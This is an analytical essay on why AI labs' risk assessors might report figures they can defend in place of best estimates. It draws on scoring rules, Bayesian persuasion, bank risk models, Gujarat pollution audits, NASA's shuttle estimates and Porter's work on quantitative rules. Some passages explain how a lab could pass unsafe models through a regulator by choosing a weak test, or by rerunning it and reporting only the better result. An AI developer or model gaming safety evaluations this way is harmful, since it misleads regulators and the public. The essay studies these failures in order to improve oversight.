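The tournament suited outcome accountability in two ways that matter for AI. Forecasters saw a question resolve about three times a month, so they could learn from mistakes, and a wrong forecast only lowered their score and ranking. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), describe what can happen when mistakes bring public blame. Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it issues more warnings. After some false alarms, they attack it again, so it issues fewer. The agency gets no better at telling real threats from harmless ones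 and only changes which mistake it makes more often. An AI lab that raised every risk rating after an embarrassing incident would be doing the same.

### Scoring a low estimate

Scoring risk assessments on outcomes is attractive because it can make an assessor's best estimate the safest figure to give. For a yes-or-no event, the simpler version of the Brier score is the squared error of the forecast probability, which runs from 0 to 1. If an event happens with probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so anyone who shades a forecast up or down to please an audience expects a worse score.

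The trouble is that the penalty for shading a small probability is tiny. Imagine a long series of events that each happen 10% of the time. One assessor always forecasts 10%, and another always forecasts 2% because it is easier to defend. The logarithmic score is an alternative whose penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Lower is better on both scores:

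| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 10%, event happens | 0.8100 | 2.303 |
| Forecast 2%, event happens | 0.9604 | 3.912 |
| Forecast 10%, no event | 0.0100 | 0.105 |
| Forecast 2%, no event | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| Average for 10% | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| Average for 2% | 0.0964 | 0.409 |
| Forecasts needed to tell them apart | about 225 | about 145 |

The low forecaster's average Brier score is only 0.0064 worse, while the difference between the two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.048 from one event to the next. With *n* independent forecasts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.048 divided by the square root of *n*. It takes 225 forecasts for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance.

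Under the logarithmic score, the low forecast's average penalty is 26% higher than the honest forecast's, compared with 7% higher under the Brier score. The logarithmic penalty also has no upper limit. If the event happens, cutting a forecast from 2% to 0.1% raises the logarithmic penalty from 3.9 to 6.9, but raises the Brier penalty only from 0.96 to just under 1. This makes the logarithmic score better at discouraging assessors from writing "practically impossible". But a lab would still need about 145 forecasts to tell the two assessors apart, because rare events provide little information under any scoring formula.

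Over a short record, the less accurate assessor often scores better. In 20 such forecasts, the chance of one event or none is 39%, and in all those cases the assessor who said 2% scores better under either rule. A manager who promoted people on that record would often promote the one who had understated the risk.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are even harder to judge by results. If the true yearly risk is 4% and an assessor reports 1%, a lab would need about 680 independent years of Brier scores to distinguish the two figures by the same two-standard-error test. There is a 66% chance that ten years would pass without a catastrophe, in which case the 1% estimate would score better the whole time. If a catastrophe did happen, the correction would come too late to be of much use.

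### Forecasts that a lab could check

A lab could instead score its staff on their forecasts of events that happen more often and have outcomes that are known sooner. Before testing a model, assessors could give a probability that it will score above 0.80 on a virology task. Before release, they could forecast whether outsiders will find a general way round the filters (a jailbreak) within 60 days, or whether the lab will record another hacking incident before its next risk report. They would then get regular feedback, as the tournament forecasters did.

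Questions with uncertain answers work best for this purpose. If events happen half the time and an assessor keeps saying 20%, about 45 independent forecasts are enough to show the error. Independent forecasts are hard to get, though, because 20 forecasts about the same model may all be wrong for the same reason. If the outcomes in each batch of 20 have a correlation of only 0.1, a lab needs about 650 forecasts to learn as much as it would from 225 independent ones. At 20 questions per release and six releases a year, that would take more than five years.

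Good scores on these questions also wouldn't prove that an assessor can estimate catastrophic risk. Suppose the 4% estimate comes from multiplying a 50% chance that someone beats the filters, a 40% chance that a person seeking mass harm is among those who do, and a 20% chance that this person succeeds. A record of jailbreak forecasts might show that the 50% should have been 80%, which would raise the total to 6.4%. But a lab couldn't use that record to check the other two figures, for which the assessor has the least evidence. It would still have to judge those by the quality of the reasoning.

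Forecasts can also change what happens. In their chapter on accountability systems, Tetlock and Mellers discuss predictions that would have been right if nobody had acted on them. If an assessor forecasts a jailbreak and engineers fix the weakness, the forecast will look wrong even though it helped prevent the jailbreak. The lab could still score the forecast by letting testers try the filters as they were when the assessor made it. It can't do the same for a forecast of what would happen if it released the model without filters, because it should never run that test in public.

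People who know they will be scored may also try to improve the score without improving the forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers might do this by adding easy questions or counting errors as "almost right". Unlike most forecasters, a lab can also influence the results. For example, it could make a forecast of few jailbreaks come true by paying outsiders less to look for them. Someone other than the forecasters would therefore have to choose the questions, set the scoring rule in advance and decide how hard the testers look.

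Another objection is that underestimating a catastrophe is much worse than overestimating it, so an assessor might deliberately call a 4% risk 10%. The Brier score would penalise this, as it should if the figure is meant to be a best estimate. The lab can put its caution into the decision instead, for example by requiring stronger safeguards once the estimated risk reaches 1%. Readers could then see both how likely the lab thinks the harm is and how much risk it is willing to accept.

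To build a public record of this kind, a lab would have to publish probabilities before the results were known and later check them against the results. Anthropic already has some of what it would need, but readers can't infer from its 0.80 cut-off on the virology tasks how likely it thought the model was to pass, and nobody can calculate a Brier score from a word such as "unlikely".

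## Why would a lab pick the number it can defend over its best estimate?

A small distortion in a risk estimate barely lowers an assessor's accuracy score, so a little more protection from blame, or a slightly better reputation for good judgement, can decide which figure the assessor reports. A lab can also get the figure it wants without anyone distorting an estimate, by choosing a test that is likely to produce it.

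### Choices that are easy to excuse

People make a defensive decision when they believe one option is best for their organisation but choose another to protect themselves. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% reported at least five.

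The researchers consider these figures conservative, since people tend to hide such behaviour and some superiors may not have passed on the invitation to take part. But the figures could also be too high, because a manager might see a defensive "component" in a decision that was still the best one available. Some of the managers' examples, such as keeping a poor IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find another, look more like inertia than self-protection.

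Having to explain oneself played a smaller part than one might expect. In 35% of the examples the motive was to avoid conflict, mostly with colleagues or subordinates, and in another 19% the manager gave in to pressure from superiors. Defensive decisions were also more common in teams that look for someone to blame after a failure. That is only a correlation, but *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) followed it up with an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Managers made more defensive decisions when their team punished people for admitting mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic. Fixing either problem removed most of the effect.

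These studies are mainly about penalties, so they are weak evidence on what happens when an assessor only has to explain a figure.

Defensive choices are not always cautious. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overpriced but bought it because everyone else was buying. Similarly, an assessor who believes a risk is 4% may write "below 1%" if every other lab does, because a mistake the whole industry made is easier to excuse.

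Fear of blame can also make people favour the status quo. In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994), subjects judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. If a new drug carried moderate or high risk, accountable subjects were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, which looked like a benefit in the 1989 experiment, but people who think this way can still avoid making a decision.

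Fear of blame could push a lab's risk figure up before a launch and down afterwards, so accountability doesn't necessarily make labs too slow to release AI systems. In a lab that launches something every two months, the launch schedule is the status quo, and anyone who asks for a delay is proposing a change. Once a system is in use, its customers would be the obvious losers if the lab withdrew it.

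### Middle options and easy comparisons

People often settle on a middle option because it seems safe. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) had 372 students choose between products that differed on two features, such as calculators with more functions but a higher chance of needing repair. On average, a product's share of choices was about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option. By analogy, an assessor hesitating between estimates of 1% and 4% might lean towards 4% once somebody adds 10% as an option.

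Simonson expected this effect to be stronger among students who thought their class would evaluate their choices. He found this in a pilot study, but in the main study the difference was only 2.6 points and not statistically significant. He suggests that students at two of the three universities did not take the prospect of evaluation seriously enough. The difference was significant at his own university, but this is weak evidence because he looked at that group separately only after the overall result fell short of his prediction.

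Another 100 students expected middle choices to attract less criticism but did not expect them to be easier to justify. Likewise, an assessor who gives a figure of 4% may face less criticism from either side than one who gives 1% or 10%, but may have no good answer when a reviewer asks where the number came from.

Accountability had a clearer effect on how students responded to a decoy, an option plainly worse than one of the others. Simonson's students chose between a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer rated 75. Some also saw a decoy, a $3.10 beer rated 75, which gave no information about which of the other two to buy. Among students who expected an evaluation, the decoy raised the share choosing the $2.80 beer from 73% to 87%. Among the others, the share rose from 64% to 67%. Across the beers and cars in the study, decoys moved choices by about 17 percentage points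 more when students expected an evaluation.

The likely reason is that nobody can dispute that the $2.80 beer beats the $3.10 one, whatever their taste in beer. A lab can likewise say truthfully that releasing a system with filters is safer than releasing it without them, but that does not settle whether to release it at all. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, a later paper, suggests a partial remedy. It reports that thinking about whether one would regret the choice oneself weakens or removes the decoy effect, while seeking a justification for other people maintains or strengthens it.

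### A reputation for skill

Experts may also hide what they think because they want to look competent. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, point to research in political economy on how effective oversight can backfire. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who cares only about seeming skilled. In his model, letting an employer see the consequences of the expert's advice is useful, but letting the employer see the advice itself can make the advice worse.

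In Prat's numerical example, applied to a lab, half of all AI systems are dangerous and half of all assessors are skilled, though assessors don't know whether they are skilled. A skilled assessor always recognises a safe system but can only guess about a dangerous one, and an unskilled assessor always guesses. Each assessor forms a private impression and then tells a manager "safe" or "dangerous". If they all report their impressions honestly, they are right 62.5% of the time.

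Suppose the manager later learns only whether the assessor was right. The manager would then put the chance that the assessor is skilled at 60% after a correct answer and 33% after a wrong one. (Prat gives 40% for the wrong answer, but his assumptions imply 33%, and the argument is the same.) Assessors therefore want to be right, and they are most likely to be right if they report their impressions honestly.

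If the manager also sees what the assessor said, a manager who expects honesty would draw these conclusions:

| Assessor said | System was | Chance that the assessor is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 67% |
| Safe | Dangerous | 50% |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 50% |
| Dangerous | Safe | 0% |

A skilled assessor never calls a safe system dangerous, so the manager concludes that anyone who does is unskilled. Consider an assessor who thinks a system is dangerous and has a two-thirds chance of being right. After an honest report, the manager would on average see a 33% chance that the assessor is skilled, compared with 56% after a report of "safe". Assessors therefore stop reporting honestly and all give the same answer whatever they think. They are right only half the time, and the manager learns nothing about who is skilled.

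Prat's theory doesn't imply that labs understate risk, because the pressure would be to say "dangerous" if skilled assessors were better at recognising dangerous systems. The pressure disappears if skilled assessors are good enough at recognising both safe and dangerous systems. In this example, assessors still report honestly if the skilled ones recognise at least 75% of dangerous systems, and seeing the reports then helps the manager learn who is skilled.

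The theory is more worrying when consequences stay hidden, because Prat finds that only fear of a visible failure deters conformity. If nobody ever learned which systems were dangerous, an assessor who said "safe" would always look more skilled than one who said "dangerous" (60% to 33%). Estimates of catastrophic risk come close to this situation.

In other ways the theory fits labs badly. Prat's expert gives only a verdict, while a lab's assessors set out evidence that reviewers can check. Most assessors also presumably care more about preventing a catastrophe than about looking clever. Finally, Prat's expert doesn't know how skilled he or she is. In a version where experts know something about their own skill, they conform less, but the main results still hold.

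According to *Costly transparency*, seeing the consequences may not help either if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. An assessor who mainly wants to be right would call a system with a 4% chance of causing a disaster "safe", because that answer is right 96% of the time, but the lab might still need to treat the system as dangerous. Asking the assessor for a probability instead of a verdict avoids this problem.

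### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Economists were able to test these ideas because of a surprise at the US Federal Reserve. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Fed's interest rates, has 19 members, 12 of whom can vote. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, most members learned that the staff had kept transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon extended this to future meetings, with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chair, had warned that publication could turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

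In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) compared meetings before and after the change. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals, as Prat's theory would suggest.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, also found a benefit. They used software to analyse the transcripts and separated each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from its discussion of policy, in which they respond to the chair. Members' use of numbers rose by 53% in the discussion of the economy. Other things were changing at the time, and the Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, so the researchers compared new members with experienced ones. New members have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publicity. The new members used more data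 and covered more topics when discussing the economy, but they spoke up less often and used less dissenting language when discussing policy.

So the same people prepared better and conformed more. To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members took up the topics each member raised. New members became more influential, particularly with Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But colleagues may take up a topic because someone presented it well, so influence is a poor measure of accuracy.

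*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It uses the committee's discussions from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. Publicity reduced dissent but made correct recommendations more likely overall, although members did better only in recessions and did worse in booms. Accuracy improved mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased. Nobody can observe the right policy directly, so these results depend on the researchers' model of how members think.

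In this case, the wish to look competent worked against the wish for a particular outcome. It could also reduce an assessor's excessive optimism about an AI system they have spent two years on. So less open disagreement in a lab's risk reports would not prove that its judgement had got worse.

Still, a lab should not expect the same overall gain. Iaryczower and colleagues count both kinds of policy error equally, but missing a catastrophic danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. Committee members also see within a few years how the economy has developed, which gives them a reason not to conform. Assessors of catastrophic risk mostly lack that reason. And people who expect publication can speak frankly elsewhere. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that Greenspan discussed policy privately with some members before meetings, although their results were stronger for the presidents of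 the regional banks alone, who had less opportunity for such talks.

### Choosing the test

A lab can honestly report its best estimate and still get a convenient figure, because the estimate depends on which test the lab ran. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how far people can sway a decision-maker just by choosing what the decision-maker will learn. In its main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a suspect but must report the findings truthfully to the judge.

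Suppose a lab and a regulator both think a new AI model has a 70% chance of being safe, and the regulator approves only models it is at least 90% sure are safe. Without a test, the regulator would approve no such models, but a perfect test would let it approve the 70% that are safe.

A lab can get more models approved by using a less accurate test. Suppose it has 900 models, 630 safe and 270 unsafe, and designs a test that passes all the safe ones and 70 (about 26%) of the unsafe ones. The regulator knows how the test works, so it is exactly 90% sure that each of the 700 passing models is safe, and it approves them all. That is 78% of the lab's models, and 10% of those approved are unsafe.

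Every reported result is true. When an assessor writes that an approved model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, that figure is the assessor's honest best estimate. The bias comes from the lab's wish for approval, which affects the assessment before anyone has an estimate to defend.

The regulator's confidence lands exactly on the threshold because the lab has no use for any more than that. If one more unsafe model passed, the regulator's confidence would fall below 90% and it would approve nothing. In general, if the starting probability of safety is *p* and the threshold is *t*, the lab's best test wins approval with probability *p*/*t*, provided that *p* is below *t*. It passes every safe model and a fraction *p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)] of the unsafe ones. Here is how this works out for different thresholds:

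| Who chooses the test | Threshold | Unsafe models that pass | Models approved | Approved models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.80 | 58% | 87.5% | 20% |
| Lab | 0.90 | 26% | 78% | 10% |
| Lab | 0.99 | 2.4% | 71% | 1% |
| Regulator, with a perfect test | Any | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The lab's test gives the regulator no net benefit. A threshold of 0.90 makes sense if approving one unsafe model does as much harm as approving nine safe ones does good. By that measure, the 630 safe approvals add 630 points, the 70 unsafe ones subtract 9 × 70 = 630, and the regulator would do equally well by refusing all 900 models.

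If the regulator kept the same values but insisted on 99% confidence, only about 6 unsafe models would pass, and the regulator would end up about 573 points ahead. A regulator can gain by demanding more confidence than it needs, because this forces the lab to build a better test. If the regulator chose the test itself, it could pick a perfect one and get the full 630 points.

Real tests are imperfect, though, and strict thresholds only help if someone can build a test good enough to meet them. Suppose the best test anyone can build passes every safe model and 5% of unsafe ones. A pass would make the regulator about 98% sure that a model is safe. With a threshold of 0.90, a regulator that chose this test would approve 71.5% of models, and about 2% of those would be unsafe. With a threshold of 0.99, it would approve nothing, whoever chose the test.

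The theory also assumes that the regulator knows how often unsafe models pass. Hardly anyone knows this for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers have few models that they know to be unsafe and could use to check a test. Without that rate, a regulator can't correct for the test's weakness, and it might believe that 10% of approved models are unsafe when the true share is much higher.

Another assumption is that the lab commits to one test and reports whatever it finds. If a lab could secretly run the 26% test twice and report only the better result, 45% of unsafe models would pass, assuming the two results were independent. About 16% of approved models would then be unsafe, but the regulator would still believe the figure was 10%. Registering tests in advance would prevent this, but the lab could still choose a weak test.

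In other respects, the theory may be too pessimistic about labs. Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuader wants approval whatever the truth is, but a lab has its own reasons to find dangers because a catastrophe would hurt it too. Outside evaluators can also run tests that the lab did not choose. Even when developers set their own pass marks, as banks have done in parts of their risk models, the results can be unfavorable. Anthropic's September model scored above the mark that Anthropic had set as notable on both virology tasks.

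A lab can also end up with a test like the one in the example without calculating anything. Testers who spend a day trying to draw out a dangerous ability will miss more than testers who spend a month, and a manager who wants to launch on Friday has a motive to believe a day is enough.

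## Do organisations that must defend risk figures report lower ones?

Banks, polluting factories and NASA have had to defend risk figures to outsiders. Researchers later checked many of those figures against actual losses, repeat measurements or other people's estimates, and often found them too low. The bank and factory studies are good enough to suggest that people understated a risk mainly when a low figure saved or earned them money, and that having to explain the figure did little to stop them.

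### Banks that rated their own borrowers

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses first. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Regulators previously sorted loans into a few broad categories and fixed the capital required for each. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A bank needed less capital if its estimate was lower.

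*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines the change in Germany, where 45 mostly large banks adopted the new system. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so the switch took up to five years. During that time, a bank's estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some loans but not for others, though it reported its estimates for both to the supervisor.

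| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Where the banks' estimates determined capital, they were below the actual default rate in all five years. Elsewhere they were about right or slightly too high. If the banks had used actual default rates, the capital they needed for the loans under the new system would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

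These averages could mislead if the two sets of loans went to different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two banks at once, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, and the bank whose capital requirement depended on the estimate gave a figure 22 to 29% lower.

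The supervisor saw both sets of estimates, so the need to explain them can't easily account for the gap, but the saving in capital can. Banks also understated risk most where it saved the most, which was at banks short of capital and on loans to the safest-looking firms, for which a small cut in the estimate brings the largest saving. One weakness of the comparison is that a bank still seeking approval for a model had an extra reason to keep its estimates accurate. Some of the gap may therefore show that supervisors had more influence while they could still refuse approval.

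Behn and colleagues don't think the banks committed outright fraud. Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system. The gap by which default rates exceeded the estimates was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. One possible reason is that banks no longer wanted their models to include bad news that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, such as doubts about its managers.

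The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew of risks their models missed. They seem to have set prices using their best estimate of the risk and given the supervisor a figure they could defend, the output of an approved model. However, the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small share of the loans.

Like the German banks, an AI lab assesses its own risk and can lose money if its estimate is high. But German supervisors could compare the banks' estimates with defaults on tens of thousands of loans, and nobody can check estimates of catastrophic AI risk that way. Banks had to check their models every year and correct any that didn't match actual defaults, and the estimates were still too low five years later.

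### When a low figure is worth most

If money is the reason banks report lower risk, the same bank should report less risk when it needs capital more. Plosser and Santos (2014) tested this in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, using large American loans that several banks had made jointly. They compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default with the median estimate among the banks sharing the loan. The data covered 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013.

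One bank's risk estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and across a whole loan portfolio the gap between banks with little capital and those with plenty reached about 1 percentage point. By the researchers' formula, cutting an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the capital needed for a typical loan by about a sixth. The pattern also held within the same bank over time, so it did not arise only because some banks are always more relaxed about risk. It was weaker for publicly listed companies, where public information leaves less room for discretion.

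Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates only with each other, not with later defaults. If every bank had understated a risk, the median would have been too low as well. Disagreement between banks also doesn't prove that any of them is biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, found that nine large American banks differed widely on the same loans, but only a few were consistently high or low. Similarly, a lower danger rating from one AI lab than from another would, on its own, be weak evidence that the first lab had deliberately lowered its figure.

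Trading losses provide a quicker check. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100, or 0.63 days a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe lost more than that. Over 497 quarterly records from 2002 to 2013, the average was 0.54 days a quarter, so the banks did not understate their risk overall. But the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it.

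Some of that jump was bad luck in chaotic markets. The researchers tried to separate luck from motive by comparing banks in the same quarter and each bank with its own record. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported risk figure on 1.17 more days in the following quarter, so the figures were less reliable when banks were weaker.

Regulators had tried to prevent this. A bank whose losses exceeded its figure on five or more days in a year faced closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. Banks that had just crossed that line went on to exceed their figures almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues suggest that a bank past the line already faces most of the penalty, so it has less to lose from exceeding its figure again. Banks past the line may also have had worse models, but the researchers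 doubt that model quality would change so sharply at that point.

A bank that understated its risk could also often escape the penalty. Suppose a bank sets its figure so low that losses exceed it on 2% of days instead of 1%. If the days are independent, the bank has a 43% chance of having four or fewer such losses in a year of 252 trading days, and so avoiding the penalty. A bank with an accurate figure has an 11% chance of being penalised through bad luck.

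Even so, the bank rule was better designed in one respect than the capability thresholds in AI labs' frameworks. It penalised banks whose figures turned out too low, so a bank could protect itself by reporting more risk. Under the labs' thresholds, a high estimate brings the extra burden.

### Auditors whom the factories paid

The best evidence on paid reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

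Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. At the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid more to auditors whose readings best matched the engineers'.

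Engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, and these showed that the audits were very inaccurate. For particulates, a common air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Nearly all of these false readings were just below the limit, where auditors placed about 37% of readings and the engineers placed 10%.

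The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, so some auditors had reported too much pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. A figure just under the limit was also less likely to attract attention. Wanting to keep a client can explain why an auditor passed a dirty plant, but an auditor who only wanted to please the client could have reported hardly any pollution. The need for a believable number probably explains why so many readings fell just under the limit.

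Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect.

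Plants under the reform also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because more accurate figures put them at risk of the regulator's harshest penalties, which it saved for plants far above the limit.

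In this experiment, the reform made auditors more accountable and the figures they reported went up, which complicates the idea that accountability pushes risk figures down. Auditors under the old system already answered to the regulator, which could take away their licences but hardly looked at their reports. The reform rewarded them for matching a second measurement, so a persuasive report was no longer enough.

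AI labs also hire some of the outsiders who test their models, and a tester who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. But unlike Gujarat's auditors, who seldom reported anything unwelcome, METR publicly criticised the argument in Anthropic's first risk report. A lab could copy Gujarat's repeat measurements for some of its evidence by having a second team rerun a virology test or attack the same filters and compare results.

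### The space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman discussed NASA's risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management. Management's figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose one.

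The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and the crew died on two of those flights. If the risk of losing a crew had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%, compared with about one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA's managers again put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. People with more at stake in the engines' reputation gave lower estimates, but this is only a handful of opinions, and Feynman gathered some of them after the accident, when it was easier to be pessimistic.

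NASA's standards also slipped. The original rule required two test engines to run without failure for twice as long as an engine would be allowed to fly. For one set of turbine blades, officials eventually set a limit of 1,375 seconds, although inspectors had already found a crack at that running time. The officials then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. They also treated earlier successful flights as evidence that a known fault was acceptable, and the same reasoning later appeared in the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

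Feynman thought that when engineers could not keep up with the launch schedule, people changed the criteria so that flights could still go ahead. NASA's management may have given a low risk figure to assure the government of the agency's success and protect its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He couldn't tell which. The case also doesn't show how much the figure was affected by managers' need to defend the programme, the money a high figure could have cost them, or their wish to fly.

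Feynman found a much better attitude among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a customer would, treated the programmers as adversaries and investigated every error seriously. He saw no gradual loosening of standards there, though they worked for the same agency under the same budget. Their job was easier in one way, because they could make software fail in a simulator without hurting anyone. A lab's testers have the same advantage when they attack a model's filters before release.

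He also pointed out that if the true risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen almost nothing go wrong, but it kept seeing cracks and damaged seals. Near misses are the closest thing an AI lab has to a record of accidents. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 after its cybersecurity incidents, whereas NASA officials found reasons to be reassured by damaged seals.

### Why distrusted officials adopt fixed rules

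NASA had rejected a failure rate based on past rocket launches, saying that crewed flight relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. Outsiders can't easily check a judgement, and they may suspect that the experts are choosing what suits them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to fixed quantitative rules because of this suspicion. He restated the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Experts the public trusts can use their discretion, while those in a weak position have to show that they only followed the method.

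American accountants were in a weak position in the 1920s and 1930s. Some of their leaders argued that figures alone are often misleading and that investors should rely on an accountant's professional judgement instead. Regulators wanted standard categories that would keep investors' confidence, and largely got them.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, changed in a similar way. Early in the twentieth century, most people accepted its figures on its authority, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book. A 1936 law then allowed flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Electricity companies and railways, which didn't want competition from public dams and canals, began to attack the Corps's assumptions about interest rates and freight. They seldom stopped a project, but they forced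 the Corps to spell out its methods.

A rival agency with its own method then reached a different answer about a dam on the Kings River in California, and the two agencies fought over it for more than a decade. Officials concluded that they needed a shared method. AI labs may have the same problem, since each writes its own framework. Two labs could follow their own rules faithfully and still disagree about very similar models.

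In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss professionals who gave up subtle analysis they would have done "with a clear conscience" if sceptical outsiders had not been criticising them. An assessor who leaves a well-founded hunch out of a risk report is doing the same thing.

But Porter also makes a good case for the rules. They stop officials from granting favours and let people who don't trust an expert check whether the expert treated everyone alike. His best example is income tax. If a government merely asked people to pay their fair share, they would dwell on their hardships and their other contributions to society. A panel of wise accountants might set fairer taxes than the tax code does, but people would soon suspect it of abusing its power. Porter still thinks professionals can have some discretion to temper the rules.

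Porter's argument is about trust, and he doesn't try to measure whether the rules made the Corps's forecasts more accurate. The evidence from German banks suggests that rules might help when the people making an estimate profit from a low one. Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules with less discretion could work better than the banks' own models. But under the old, simple categories, a bank needed the same capital to lend to a safe company as to a shaky one that paid more interest, so it had a reason to choose the shaky one.

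The banks' approved models were better at telling which borrowers would default than the models still awaiting approval, even though the approved models' estimates were too low overall. A regulator could therefore use a bank's model to rank borrowers and use actual defaults to set the overall level of the estimates. An AI lab's assessors may also be good at judging which of two AI models is more dangerous, but there is no record of catastrophes to correct the level of their estimates against.

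## What went wrong with safety cases in other industries?

British regulators adopted safety cases partly to reduce box-ticking. Until the 1970s, British law gave each industry its own detailed safety rules, usually written after an accident. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes how a government committee found that these rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date by the time they took effect. The alternative was to make whoever creates a risk explain how they control it.

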